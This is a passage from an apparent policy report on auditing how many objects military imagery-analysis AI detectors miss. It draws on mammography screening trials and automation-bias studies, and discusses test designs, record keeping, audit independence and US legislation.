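The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. Gommers and colleagues showed, as they had set out to, that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, but they did not show that AI lowered it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the 12 percent as a reduction, which overstates the evidence.

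The difference in recall was statistically significant, but it came mostly from more cancers being detected at screening. The published rates imply about 340 screen-detected cancers with AI and 260 without, and about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its recall would still have been 78 percent. Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused symptoms, and finding those would raise measured recall without preventing an interval cancer.

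Some interval cancers were visible on the mammogram and overlooked, but others were too faint to see or grew afterwards. Radiologists have to go back to the old image to tell them apart.

### Later discoveries in intelligence

The nearest equivalent in intelligence is a launcher that another source reveals after the detector has processed an image of the place. That source might be an intercepted signal, an informant or the launcher firing. After a war, troops may find vehicles or records of where units had been. An office could collect such cases and check each against its archive.

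Suppose other sources locate 50 launchers. The archive has an image from the right place and time for 30 of them, and trained analysts can see the launcher in 20 of those images. If the detector had flagged 12 of the 20, its recall for these launchers would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 81 percent. The analysts should judge visibility without knowing where the launcher was or whether the detector found it, and the images they review should include similar places with no launcher. Otherwise they may count a vague shape as a visible launcher because they expect one to be there.

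The office must list the launchers that the detector found as well as those it missed, but leave out any that the other source located only because of a detection. The list is then a second search in the capture-recapture sense and has the same weakness. A launcher that fires or transmits is easier to discover, and it may also have been in the open when the satellite passed. One that stayed hidden for the whole war may never appear on any list.

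Timing is a greater problem here than in medicine. A tumour stays in the patient, and Swedish women return for screening every one and a half to two years. A launcher can leave within minutes, so when analysts find one, an image from the day before may correctly show an empty field. There is also no date by which most missed launchers will have been found.

The design of the Swedish trial could solve part of this problem. An office could randomly assign scenes to accept-or-reject review or to a full search, then count the missed launchers discovered later in each group. It would not need to learn of every miss, provided that a missed launcher was equally likely to be discovered in both groups. The comparison would show which procedure misses fewer launchers, but not the recall of either. It would also need many scenes. The trial followed nearly 106,000 women, and the roughly 175 interval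 cancers among them were too few to establish whether AI had reduced their number.

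## Testing analysts and detector together

An office can know its detector's recall and still not know how many objects its analysts will find. Analysts wrongly reject some correct detections. If they can see the whole frame, they also find some of the objects the detector missed. The recall of the whole team is

team recall = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *m*

Here *r* is the detector's recall, *a* is the share of correctly flagged objects that analysts accept, and *m* is the share of the detector's misses that analysts find on their own. When analysts see only a queue of crops, *m* is close to zero. When they see the whole frame, *m* may be substantial, but a test of unaided analysts can't measure it, because the detector's boxes affect where people look and how they judge what they see.

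In the earlier example, the detector flagged 70 percent of the launchers and analysts accepted 95 percent of those, so 66.5 percent were both flagged and accepted. Suppose the same analysts, working without the detector, would find half of the 30 percent it missed. If the boxes had no effect on their search, they would add 15 percentage points, and team recall would be 81.5 percent. If the boxes cut that share, *m*, from 50 to 20 percent, team recall would be 72.5 percent. Finding out which figure is right requires testing people with the boxes on their screens. Much of the evidence from such tests comes from breast cancer screening, where software has marked suspicious areas on X-rays for more than 20 years.

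### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

In an earlier British trial, 50 practitioners read 180 sets of mammograms with and without marks from a program called R2 ImageChecker. On average the marks made no significant difference. But the program had missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how people respond when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases. Thirty had cancer, and the program had correctly marked only ten of those. Twenty readers from the trial saw the cases with the program's marks, and 19 other readers saw them without. The table gives the share of decisions that correctly called a patient with cancer back for more tests:

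| Cancers | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. With those left out, readers found 33 percent of the unmarked cancers with the program and 54 percent without it.

The marks probably don't account for the whole gap. The researchers added the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers at random. The first group, who read with marks, did nine points worse even on the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. That difference could be chance, or the first group could have been less skilled or more reluctant to call patients back. Those readers also knew from the trial that the program usually marked cancers, and nobody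 told them that it would miss two thirds of them this time.

Many of them didn't notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. An office that asks its analysts whether the detector misses much could get equally favourable answers.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop with current AI. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided, then judged the same cases with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's recall fell from 71 percent (ten cancers) to 39 percent (between five and six).

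Each reader was compared with themselves, which removes the problem of unequal groups. However, everybody read the cases unaided first. In the second round, readers also cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, 39 percent compared with 21 percent in the first. They called back fewer women in both kinds of case, so part of the drop may come from greater caution about calling women back on the second reading. If half the readers had started with the AI, the researchers could have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of reading order.

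Both studies included far more software failures than would occur in a clinic, so they can't be used to estimate how many cancers a screening programme would miss because of such failures. In the Swedish trial described earlier, AI support increased the number of cancers detected. The results are compatible, because extra detections among the many cancers that the software marks can outnumber extra misses among the few that it doesn't.

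### Where people look

An eye tracker can help explain why people overlook unmarked objects. It records fixations, the places where the eyes rest. Researchers draw a circle around each fixation to represent the area of sharp vision, then calculate what share of the image the circles cover. If a missed object lies outside every circle, the person probably never looked at it. If it lies inside one, the person looked at it but either failed to recognise it or dismissed it.

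In *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked 47 untrained people as they searched noisy pictures for a target. For some of them, a simulated detector marked 75 percent of the targets and 10 percent of the other objects. In the first of two experiments, people with marks did better overall than people without them, but they missed more of the unmarked targets and looked at less of the picture. In the second experiment, the marks helped people identify a target rather than locate it. People with marks again looked at less of the picture but did not miss significantly more unmarked targets.

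People may search less because they stop sooner. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) attributes early stopping to cues that are relevant to the task, and a detector's boxes are relevant in this way.

People can look at less of an image without losing accuracy. For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5 percent of the breast instead of 11.1 percent, and reading time hardly changed. But they became better at telling cancers from healthy cases. The chance that they rated a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case rose from 93 to 97 percent. The researchers describe the search with AI support as more efficient.

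As in the Swedish trial, a result for all cancers can hide a loss on the unmarked ones. If software marks 90 percent of cancers, and recall rises by 8 percentage points on those but falls by 32 on the rest, overall recall still rises by 4 points.

Boxes can make people look at more of the image. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes. With boxes, they looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer per image. But the researchers analysed eye movements only for the 96 images in which a box correctly marked a lesion, so we can't tell from this result how people search when the detector has missed something.

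The same study also included 12 X-rays with a lesion and no box at all:

| | Found with boxes switched on | Found with boxes switched off | Decisions that agreed with the boxes, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 8 | 7 | 71% |
| Radiologist 2 | 2 | 8 | 95% |
| Radiologist 3 | 7 | 5 | 77% |

With three people and 12 lesions, chance could explain much of this. An auditor should still report results for each analyst, because an average could hide one person who nearly always goes along with the detector.

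Eye tracking can't replace a count of missed objects. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 without AI. Fixations fell by only 6 percent, while recall fell by almost half. Perhaps many readers looked at the cancer and took the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. Alberdi and colleagues suspected this too. In the original trial, readers who had been unsure about a healthy patient tended to judge the case more correctly with the program, which suggests that they used missing marks as reassurance. If analysts do the same with a doubtful shape under a tree, making them look at more of the frame won't solve the problem.

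### Cued tanks and missing boxes

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports the experiment closest to a military search, which is also one of the oldest. Sixteen people, half of them Army personnel, sat in a room with hilly landscapes projected on the walls and looked for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier. One trial in ten also contained a nuclear weapon, which had no arrow. It stood out more from the background than the other targets, and participants were told to give it priority.

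The arrows greatly reduced the time people needed to find a mine. But participants reported the nuclear weapon in 72 percent of trials where it appeared with an uncued soldier, and only 53 percent of trials where it appeared with a cued tank.

Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, so when an arrow led quickly to a tank, the participant had little time to notice anything else. Analysts who can keep searching after they accept a detection might do better than these participants. But analysts whose software loads the next image after each verdict, as the whale-review software does, are in much the same position. The tanks also looked different from the soldiers, so the arrow may not be the only reason for the gap.

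A supervisor might hope to spot the problem from how long analysts spend on each image. De Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024), in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, found that this can fail. They asked people online to count the animals in 30 aquarium photographs, with about 36 people for each version of the task:

| Boxes on the photograph | Average counting error | Average time |
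|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 animals | 18.6 seconds |
| All animals correctly boxed | 1.5 | 17.0 seconds |
| Half of the correct boxes removed | 2.2 | 17.9 seconds |
| As many false boxes added as correct ones | 2.5 | 21.9 seconds |

Removing half of the boxes raised the error by almost half, but people spent about the same time on each photograph. False boxes raised both the error and the time. Monitoring review times would therefore reveal a detector with many false alarms, but not one that missed half of the objects.

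Counts were still better with half of the boxes than with none. This result may overstate the benefit of real detectors, because the researchers removed boxes at random, so many of the unmarked animals were easy to see.

### Better detectors and experienced users

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied how detectors might help people who monitor nuclear sites. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, they had people look for a letter T with a perfectly centred crossbar among similar shapes. Without help, people gave the right answer for 79 percent of images. The researchers then added boxes from simulated detectors that were right for 50 to 95 percent of images. Even the least accurate detector helped, and more accurate ones helped more.

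The more accurate the detector, the faster people answered and the fewer of its errors they noticed. They had particular trouble with targets the detector had missed, since they had to search the whole image to find one but only had to look inside a false box to reject it. They often overlooked more than half of these missed targets. In a test without boxes, they answered correctly for 72 percent of the images that contained a target.

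A better detector can leave fewer objects undiscovered even if analysts find a smaller share of what it misses. Suppose one detector misses 30 of 100 objects and analysts find 40 percent of those, which leaves 18. A better detector misses only 10, but analysts trust it more and find 10 percent of those, which leaves nine. The office should buy the better detector, but it shouldn't assume that analysts will still find 40 percent of the misses, since that would give an estimate of six undiscovered objects instead of nine.

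Expertise may offer some protection against a detector's errors. The Sandia researchers also asked people to look for nuclear cooling towers in photographs, with a detector that was right 80 percent of the time. Novices did worse when the detector was wrong than when they had no detector. A small group of nuclear experts did no worse, although they too found it harder to correct a missed tower than a false box.

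Reviews of the wider research on automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's mistakes, have reached similar conclusions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it had experts do realistic tasks. Three of the nine also did, and they found much weaker evidence of automation bias. Many of the other six paid people online to do tasks in which they had no stake.

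In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy showed automation bias in 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for the general public. The study counted automation bias only when someone changed a correct identification to follow wrong advice. It didn't test whether people overlook an object when the machine gives no advice, which is the risk when a detector misses something.

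The mammogram readers were also experts working on a familiar task, yet when they used software they found far fewer of the cancers it had not marked. Experts probably resist a detector's mistakes best when the object is obvious once they look at it, as a cooling tower usually is. A launcher under a camouflage net is harder to recognize, as a faint cancer is.

None of these experiments used satellite or drone imagery. They give good reason to expect that boxes will reduce *m*, but an office can't use their values for its own analysts.

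### A test with three arms

An office can measure the effect by having its analysts work in three ways:

- They search the imagery without a detector.
- They see the whole frame with the detector's boxes on it.
- They see only a queue of crops around the boxes.

Comparing unaided search with the boxed frame shows how much the boxes distract analysts from objects the detector missed. Comparing the boxed frame with the queue shows how much analysts gain from seeing the surrounding ground.

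The auditor needs imagery with reliable reference labels, from repeated searches or planted targets. The auditor runs the detector with its usual threshold, lists the objects it misses, and divides the scenes into three sets, A, B and C, with similar terrain and similar objects. Analysts go into three groups at random:

| | Unaided | Whole frame with boxes | Cropped queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Set A | Set B | Set C |
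| Group 2 | Set B | Set C | Set A |
| Group 3 | Set C | Set A | Set B |

Every analyst works in all three arms but never sees the same scene twice, and every scene appears in all three arms. Unusually good analysts or unusually hard scenes therefore can't favour one arm. Within each group, analysts should work through the arms in different orders, which avoids the problem in Taib and colleagues' study.

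Each arm of the test gets the same number of analyst hours. If the office normally has more imagery than people can search, the test should too. An object in a scene that nobody opened counts as missed. Analysts working from the detector's queue may finish early. The auditor should decide in advance whether they then search unflagged ground, review more detections or stop, since this choice can change the result.

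An invented result with 300 objects shows why the auditor should score the detector's misses separately:

| | Flagged objects found, of 210 | Missed objects found, of 90 | All objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 126 | 36 | 54% |
| Whole frame with boxes | 189 | 18 | 69% |
| Cropped queue | 200 | 2 | 67% |

Total recall is almost equal with the boxed frame and the queue, and much higher with either than in unaided search. But unaided analysts found twice as many of the detector's misses as analysts with a boxed frame, and 18 times as many as analysts with a queue. Whether the office can accept that loss depends on what the 90 objects are. The auditor should also count false reports in each arm, because an analyst who marks every shadow will find many missed objects.

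A test with 90 missed objects can detect only a large effect. If each object were an independent trial, the 20-point gap between 36 and 18 finds out of 90 would have a 95 percent range of about 7 to 33 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take more than 600 missed objects. The real range is wider because objects in the same scene tend to be missed together and analysts differ. The auditor can estimate this wider range by resampling whole scenes and whole analysts.

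Auditors are likely to fill a test with objects to limit the number of scenes they need. This makes the analysts look better than they are, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when they appeared in half of the images, 16 percent when they appeared in a tenth, and 30 percent when they appeared in one in a hundred.

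Comparing the arms doesn't fully remove this error. Kunar reports that Drew and colleagues later found that a wrong cue does more harm when targets are rare, so a test with many targets may also understate how much the boxes distract people. But a realistic test can be very large. At one object per hundred tiles, a test with 300 objects needs 30,000 tiles. An auditor might settle for one object per ten tiles, mix the test scenes into several weeks of ordinary work, and treat the measured harm as a minimum.

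The analysts should have used the detector long enough to form habits, and they shouldn't know that the test is about missed objects. Otherwise they may search the unmarked ground much more carefully than they normally would.

### Imagery that nobody would have viewed

Defenders of accept-or-reject review can reasonably reply that, without it, often nobody would look at the imagery at all. According to Pierson's *Sensing the Threat*, the US office that interpreted Cold War satellite film was already exploring computer methods because its analysts had too much to look at. A fair comparison therefore holds the analysts' time fixed, not the amount of imagery.

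Suppose a team has 100 hours and 1,000 scenes, with one vehicle in each. Searching a scene in full takes an hour, and analysts find 80 percent of the vehicles in the scenes they search. The detector flags 60 percent of all the vehicles and draws 6,000 boxes. Analysts need six seconds for each box and accept 95 percent of the real vehicles:

| Use of the analysts' time | Hours | Vehicles found, of 1,000 |
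|---|---|---|
| Unaided search of 100 random scenes | 100 | 80 |
| Review of all the boxes | 10 | 570 |
| Review of all the boxes, then a search of 90 random scenes | 100 | about 588 |

The detector's advantage here is so large that the distraction from boxes hardly matters. In the last row, the 90 scenes contain 36 vehicles that the detector missed, and the example assumes that analysts find half of them. The 90 hours of review give the office evidence of how much the detector misses, as well as 18 more vehicles, which may seem few for the time spent.

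The advantage depends on where analysts would have looked. If *f* is the share of the vehicles that are in the imagery analysts would have opened, and *u* is the share of those they would find, reviewing boxes finds more vehicles as long as

*r* × *a* > *u* × *f*

With the numbers above, reviewing the detector's boxes finds more vehicles than unaided search only if *f* is below 0.57 / 0.8, or 71 percent. When analysts pick scenes at random, *f* is only 10 percent, but experienced analysts don't pick at random. If they know the airfields and depots where three quarters of the vehicles are, and have time to search those places, they will find 60 percent of all vehicles unaided, compared with 57 percent by reviewing boxes. On unfamiliar ground, where the detector's recall might fall to 30 percent, the limit on *f* falls to 36 percent.

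The argument can also hold for most objects and fail for the important ones. Suppose the detector flags only 5 percent of launchers of a new type, while analysts recognise them as easily as any other vehicle. Analysts would find fewer than 5 percent of these launchers by reviewing boxes, and 8 percent by searching 100 random scenes. By switching from search to review, the team would find 490 more vehicles overall but fewer of these launchers.

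The imagery that nobody views is a strong reason to run the detector on everything, but a weaker reason for analysts to spend all their time reviewing its boxes. In the example, that review takes a tenth of the available hours. Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, made a similar case for using AI to free people's time. Lopez reports in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* that NGA's analysts may spend as much as half their time on familiar activity in places where everybody is already looking. Kalweit wanted them to spend more time on unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places.

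If analysts spend the saved hours on unflagged imagery, they will search the ground where a detector is most likely to miss things. If managers instead use those hours for reviewing more flagged boxes, or cut the number of analysts, nobody will search that ground. An auditor can check which happened by comparing the hours analysts spent on unflagged imagery before and after the detector was introduced.

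### Searching before the boxes appear

Analysts who search a frame before seeing the detector's boxes can't be distracted by them during that search. Kunar tested this by asking people with no medical training to look for cancers she had inserted into mammograms. Marks flagging possible cancers appeared either with the mammogram or only after the person had searched it. People missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first, without raising more false alarms.

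Analysts who search before seeing the detector's boxes may still search less carefully than they would without a detector. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people who expected marks to follow looked at less of the image than people who expected none. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that the software acts as a "safety net". Searching first is probably still better than seeing the boxes immediately, but it isn't the same as an independent search by a second person.

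The order requires a full search of every frame, which uses up most of the time that a detector saves. An office with too much imagery to search in full could use it for a few important areas, or for live drone video that an analyst is watching anyway.

Letting analysts decide when to see the boxes is a less reliable solution. In another of Kunar's experiments, 20 people could call up the marks but did so on only 34 percent of trials. People who don't ask for the marks avoid the distraction but lose the detector's help.

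### More boxes or better marks

Gastelum and colleagues recommend lowering the score threshold, because people correct false alarms more easily than misses. This is the only remedy here that also helps analysts who see only a queue of crops. However, extra marks can slow people down or make them less accurate, even when the whole frame is visible. False boxes made people's counts worse in the aquarium experiment. In the British study, readers took a median of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The British researchers want software makers to reduce misses without adding marks, which requires a better detector and not just a lower threshold.

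Marking objects with dots instead of boxes may help in crowded scenes. When de Witte and colleagues replaced the boxes with a red dot at the centre of each animal, the average counting error fell from 1.5 to 0.7. They had suspected that people mistake the shapes formed by overlapping boxes for extra boxes. Dots might also hide less of the ground around a vehicle. However, the researchers didn't test dots with some of the animals left unmarked.

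People have a poor memory for where they have looked. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes earlier research in which people examined a scene for three seconds and then couldn't reliably mark where their eyes had rested. An office therefore shouldn't rely on analysts' assurances that they have checked the whole frame. It also shouldn't expect to fix the problem by showing analysts their eye movements, because the paper reports that simple feedback of this kind didn't help people search.

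### Asking people to look for missed objects

Every review screen that shows unflagged ground should have a button for adding an object. The button is easy to add, and it lets analysts record a launcher that would otherwise end up in a separate log or go unrecorded. But the number of button presses doesn't measure how many objects the detector missed, because a month without any could mean that the detector missed nothing or that the analysts stopped looking.

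*More Ways to Teach the Machine to See*, from the street-photograph mapping company Mapillary, describes a separate task for contributors called "spotting missed objects". Contributors had already checked more than three million detections by accepting or rejecting them. In the new task, the software divides a photograph into six tiles and shows how many objects of one type, such as traffic lights for cyclists, the detector has found in each. The contributor rejects a tile if the detector has missed an object of that type, even if it found others. Rejected images go to professional annotators, who draw the missing boxes for training.

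This is better than a button because a contributor must answer for every tile, so "nothing missed" is recorded as an observation instead of left as an empty field. If an imagery office chose the tiles at random from the unflagged imagery, the answers could also serve as a sampling audit.

The company gives no figures on how many missed objects its contributors find. Contributors earn points for every image they finish, so they can earn points fastest by glancing at each tile and confirming it. An office that copied the task should include tiles where the detector is known to have missed objects, record how many of those objects each analyst finds, and hide the detector's count from the analysts.

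### Regular searches without the detector

Analysts could also spend a fixed part of each month searching random scenes with the detector switched off. None of the experiments described here tested whether this makes people better at noticing missed objects when the detector is back on. It might, since people miss more targets when targets are rare, and in the Sandia experiments they noticed fewer misses when the detector made fewer. Planting objects that the detector has missed, and telling analysts afterwards which ones they overlooked, might strengthen the effect, but this is also untested.

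Regular unaided search has a firmer basis as a form of measurement, because it amounts to a small sampling audit every month. If the number of missed vehicles per scene doubles after a software update or the first snow, the office gets an early warning that it wouldn't find in the review log. The scenes have to be random, and the hours have to be protected. Managers will be tempted to cancel the search first when work piles up, because unflagged imagery, unlike the queue of boxes, has no visible backlog.

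## What an independent audit would need

Every method of counting missed objects depends on records that the office has to create while the detector is running, so an auditor who arrives in December can't establish what the detector searched in June unless the software logged it then. The auditor also needs the freedom to choose the sample and report the results, but neither the detector's vendor nor the office that runs it has much reason to grant this.

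### Records to keep

| Record | What it has to contain | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing log | Every tile received, with the time, the model version and whether processing finished | Tell a tile with no detections from one the detector never searched |
| Settings log | The threshold and filters in force for each user, and every change to them | Measure the recall that users actually got |
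| Discarded candidates | The place and score of each candidate below the threshold | Sample doubtful tiles more heavily, or find out how many misses a lower threshold would recover |
| Review log | What each analyst saw, for how long, and each verdict | Separate objects the detector missed from objects the analysts rejected |
| Unflagged imagery | The tiles or frames at full resolution | Search for missed objects |
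| Outside reports | Objects that other sources revealed, with the time and place | Check later discoveries against the detector's output |

An auditor would need the processing log, which an office could easily overlook because a database of detections may seem to do the same job. If the software saves only one row per box, an auditor can't use the database to tell a tile where the detector found nothing from a tile it never processed, because neither has a row.

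Suppose an area of 10,000 tiles contains 1,000 vehicles, spread evenly, and a server fault stops the detector from processing 2,000 of the tiles. The detector finds 560 of the 800 vehicles in the tiles it processes, or 70 percent. An auditor without a log of which tiles were processed would divide 560 by 1,000 and report a recall of 56 percent. With the log, the auditor can report that recall was 70 percent on the processed tiles and that 200 vehicles were missed because of the server fault. The office can repair that fault without changing the detector.

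Commanders also need to know which ground has been searched and how reliably. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a valley hides a launcher. If a detector with a recall of 70 percent searches the valley and flags nothing, the chance falls to about 3 percent. If its recall on that ground is only 30 percent, the chance falls to about 7 percent. If nobody has searched the valley, the chance stays at 10 percent. A map that shows only detections looks the same in all three cases. Maps should use separate colours for ground without a usable image, ground the detector hasn't processed, ground it has searched without flagging anything, and ground that a person has also searched.

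The log would be small. GATR's search of Pennsylvania covered the equivalent of about 53,000 tiles. At 200 bytes a row, logging them all would take about 11 megabytes, while the uncompressed colour pixels of a single tile take 75 megabytes. Keeping all the imagery would take about 4 terabytes. An office that can't store that much, which is most likely with drone video, can have a computer draw the audit sample as soon as the detector has run and keep only the sampled tiles, but it then can't check later discoveries against the rest of the imagery.

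If the office keeps the imagery and an exact copy of the detector, the auditor can recreate the discarded candidates by running the detector again. The auditor should first confirm that the copy draws the same boxes as the original on some flagged tiles. The auditor can't recover lost imagery or an unrecorded threshold that a user chose. Maven's users could set their own thresholds, so an auditor who ran its detectors at a default threshold might measure a recall that differed from every unit's actual recall.

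The review log has to distinguish boxes that analysts rejected from boxes they never reached. If a shift ends with 300 boxes still in the queue and the software records them as rejected, an auditor will wrongly blame the analysts for missing any launchers in those boxes.

Vendors may treat some of these records as their own property. Section 6602 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 could help. It requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to supply template contract terms that cover technical data rights and reduce dependence on proprietary information, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), an entry in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws. Agency heads only have to consider the terms, but these could include a right to the discarded candidates and to a copy of each model version.

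### Who controls the audit

An audit is independent if it can't be influenced by anyone who benefits from a high recall figure. Vendors benefit. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that firms with models accredited by NGA could gain an advantage when they compete for contracts. The programme office that bought the detector also benefits, because a low figure could lead others to question its judgement and budget. Both should supply records, explain them and point out factual errors, but neither should pick the sample, label it, see the results early or decide what to publish.

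Whoever picks the tiles can raise the figure by leaving out difficult ground. Random selection prevents this only if the office hands over its complete list of tiles before the auditor generates the random numbers. If the office knew the numbers beforehand, it could put easy tiles on the lines they would select.

The people who label the sample need the right clearances and experience, so they will often come from the same agency. That is acceptable if they work for a different manager and can't see the detector's boxes. The contractors who labelled the detector's training images are a poor choice, because they would probably overlook the same kinds of half-hidden vehicles in the audit.

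Labels should be final before the vendor sees which objects its detector missed. Otherwise the vendor can dispute every missed object as a shadow or a wreck, while it has no reason to dispute the ones its detector found. If the detector found 700 of 1,000 vehicles and the vendor persuades the auditor to remove 60 of the 300 misses from the labels, recall rises from 70 to 74 percent. A fair appeal process would have people recheck found and missed objects together, without knowing which ones the detector had found.

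Whoever controls publication can distort the recall figure even when every audit is conducted honestly. Suppose true recall is 70 percent and each audit has a standard error of 5 points. A vendor that commissions five audits and publishes only the best will report about 76 percent on average. To prevent this, the auditor should register each audit with somebody outside the programme before the audit begins, and report every registered audit.

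The auditor also shouldn't depend on the goodwill of the agency's leaders, whose views can change. Kraus writes that the official who in 2022 took over the agency running much of Maven began as a sharp sceptic and was fully convinced of the project's value within a few years.

### NGA's accreditation programme

The existing programme closest to such an audit is NGA's Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), which the agency launched as a pilot in 2024. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the methods and robustness of a programme's procedures for developing and testing models. This is useful because a recall figure from a badly designed test is unreliable. But evaluating test procedures is different from measuring how many objects a model misses in daily use, and NGA's announcement doesn't mention recall.

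Vice Admiral Whitworth's case for accreditation was mainly about wrong identifications. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), he said that positive identification determines whether the United States is correct or has to make "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". A false alarm or a misnamed object can lead to such an apology, but a missed launcher seldom does, even though it can kill the troops it is aimed at. Whitworth also described training models to find anomalies "while we might be asleep or while we're not looking at a particular image", and a miss is least likely to be discovered in those images.

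NGA had accredited two models by November 2025. In 2026 it invited companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day process, and SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) gives 21 July as its end date. SpaceNews reports that models that pass are considered vetted for operational use. Testing a model before an agency uses it can show that it performs poorly, but can't measure its recall on imagery it processes later.

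NGA would also have a conflict of interest if it judged Maven. DefenseScoop reports that the agency manages the entire development process for Maven's computer vision, so it would be examining its own work. There may be some separation inside the agency, as Albon (2025), in *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*, reports that NGA has created two new director positions to oversee AI standards and programmes. Separate directors can improve quality control, but both answer to the head of NGA.

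Accreditation would help users more if NGA's model assessment cards gave recall for each important object class and terrain type, along with its range, threshold and the date of the imagery. A card could also list recall in the field separately, marked "not measured" until somebody measures it.

### What the law requires

Congress has passed several provisions on testing military and intelligence AI. The ones below could all support an audit of missed objects, but none requires anyone to measure a detector's recall in the field.

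Section 3334m of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to set minimum guidelines for evaluating AI models. Since December 2023, it has suggested continuous monitoring, performance objectives that agencies can enforce in contracts, and rules on how to audit models and which documents to give an auditor. The words "such as by" make these suggestions optional, but the suggestions probably still give the Director enough authority to require all the records listed above without a new law.

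Congress added to that section in December 2025. Section 6602 requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of its AI, including its efficacy and seven other qualities, but doesn't specify a measure. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* comes closer to specifying one by requiring testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common uses, including object detection. A benchmark for object detection would very likely include recall or a measure based on it. However, the section doesn't require agencies to repeat the test on the imagery they process after buying the model.

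For the Pentagon, the main provision is in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). It creates a team, led by the department's chief digital and AI officer, that has until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The Secretary of Defense must then use the framework to assess every major AI system by January 2028 and brief Congress on progress. A system can count as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. Maven Smart System, which all the armed services use, very likely qualifies.

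The framework has to include performance standards and test procedures, but the team chooses the measures. Most of the team's named members come from offices that buy AI, develop it or run information systems. The operational test office isn't named, although the Secretary may add it. The team also has to set the level of assessment for each use according to its risk. The framework isn't due until June 2027, so Congress or the Secretary could still tell the team to include field recall for detectors.

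The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the committee reported it in May, would go further on targeting. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to review every intelligence workflow that uses AI to inform lethal targeting. The Director would have to tell Congress whether people must review AI outputs before release, and how agencies explain a tool's limits to its users. Another provision would set up a regular review of the agencies' test methods and benchmarks.

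Rules written for AI can easily fail to cover missed objects, as two other parts of the bill show. Section 706 would require AI outputs used for lethal targeting to carry a label naming the model and the task it performed. A detector produces no output for a launcher it misses, so there would be nothing to label. Section 703 would have agencies track incidents, but only those that compromise an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A launcher missed by a detector that is running normally wouldn't count.

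| Provision | What it requires or proposes | How an agency could comply without counting missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Title 50, section 3334m | Guidelines for evaluating models | Monitor the share of boxes that analysts accept |
| Section 6602 | Tracking of AI performance by agency heads | Report precision from the review log |
| Section 6603 | Testing standards that cover object detection | Score each model once, before buying it |
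| Section 1533 | Assessment of major Pentagon AI systems | Assess the whole platform without testing each detector |
| Senate bill, section 706 | Labels on AI outputs for targeting | Label every box and leave unflagged ground blank |

These proposals may change before they become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence authorization act as one of its nine divisions, so an inspector should check the final wording there. Congress could amend section 6602 by adding "including, for any system that detects objects, the share of objects missed in operational use" after the words "track and evaluate performance".

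### Who could carry it out

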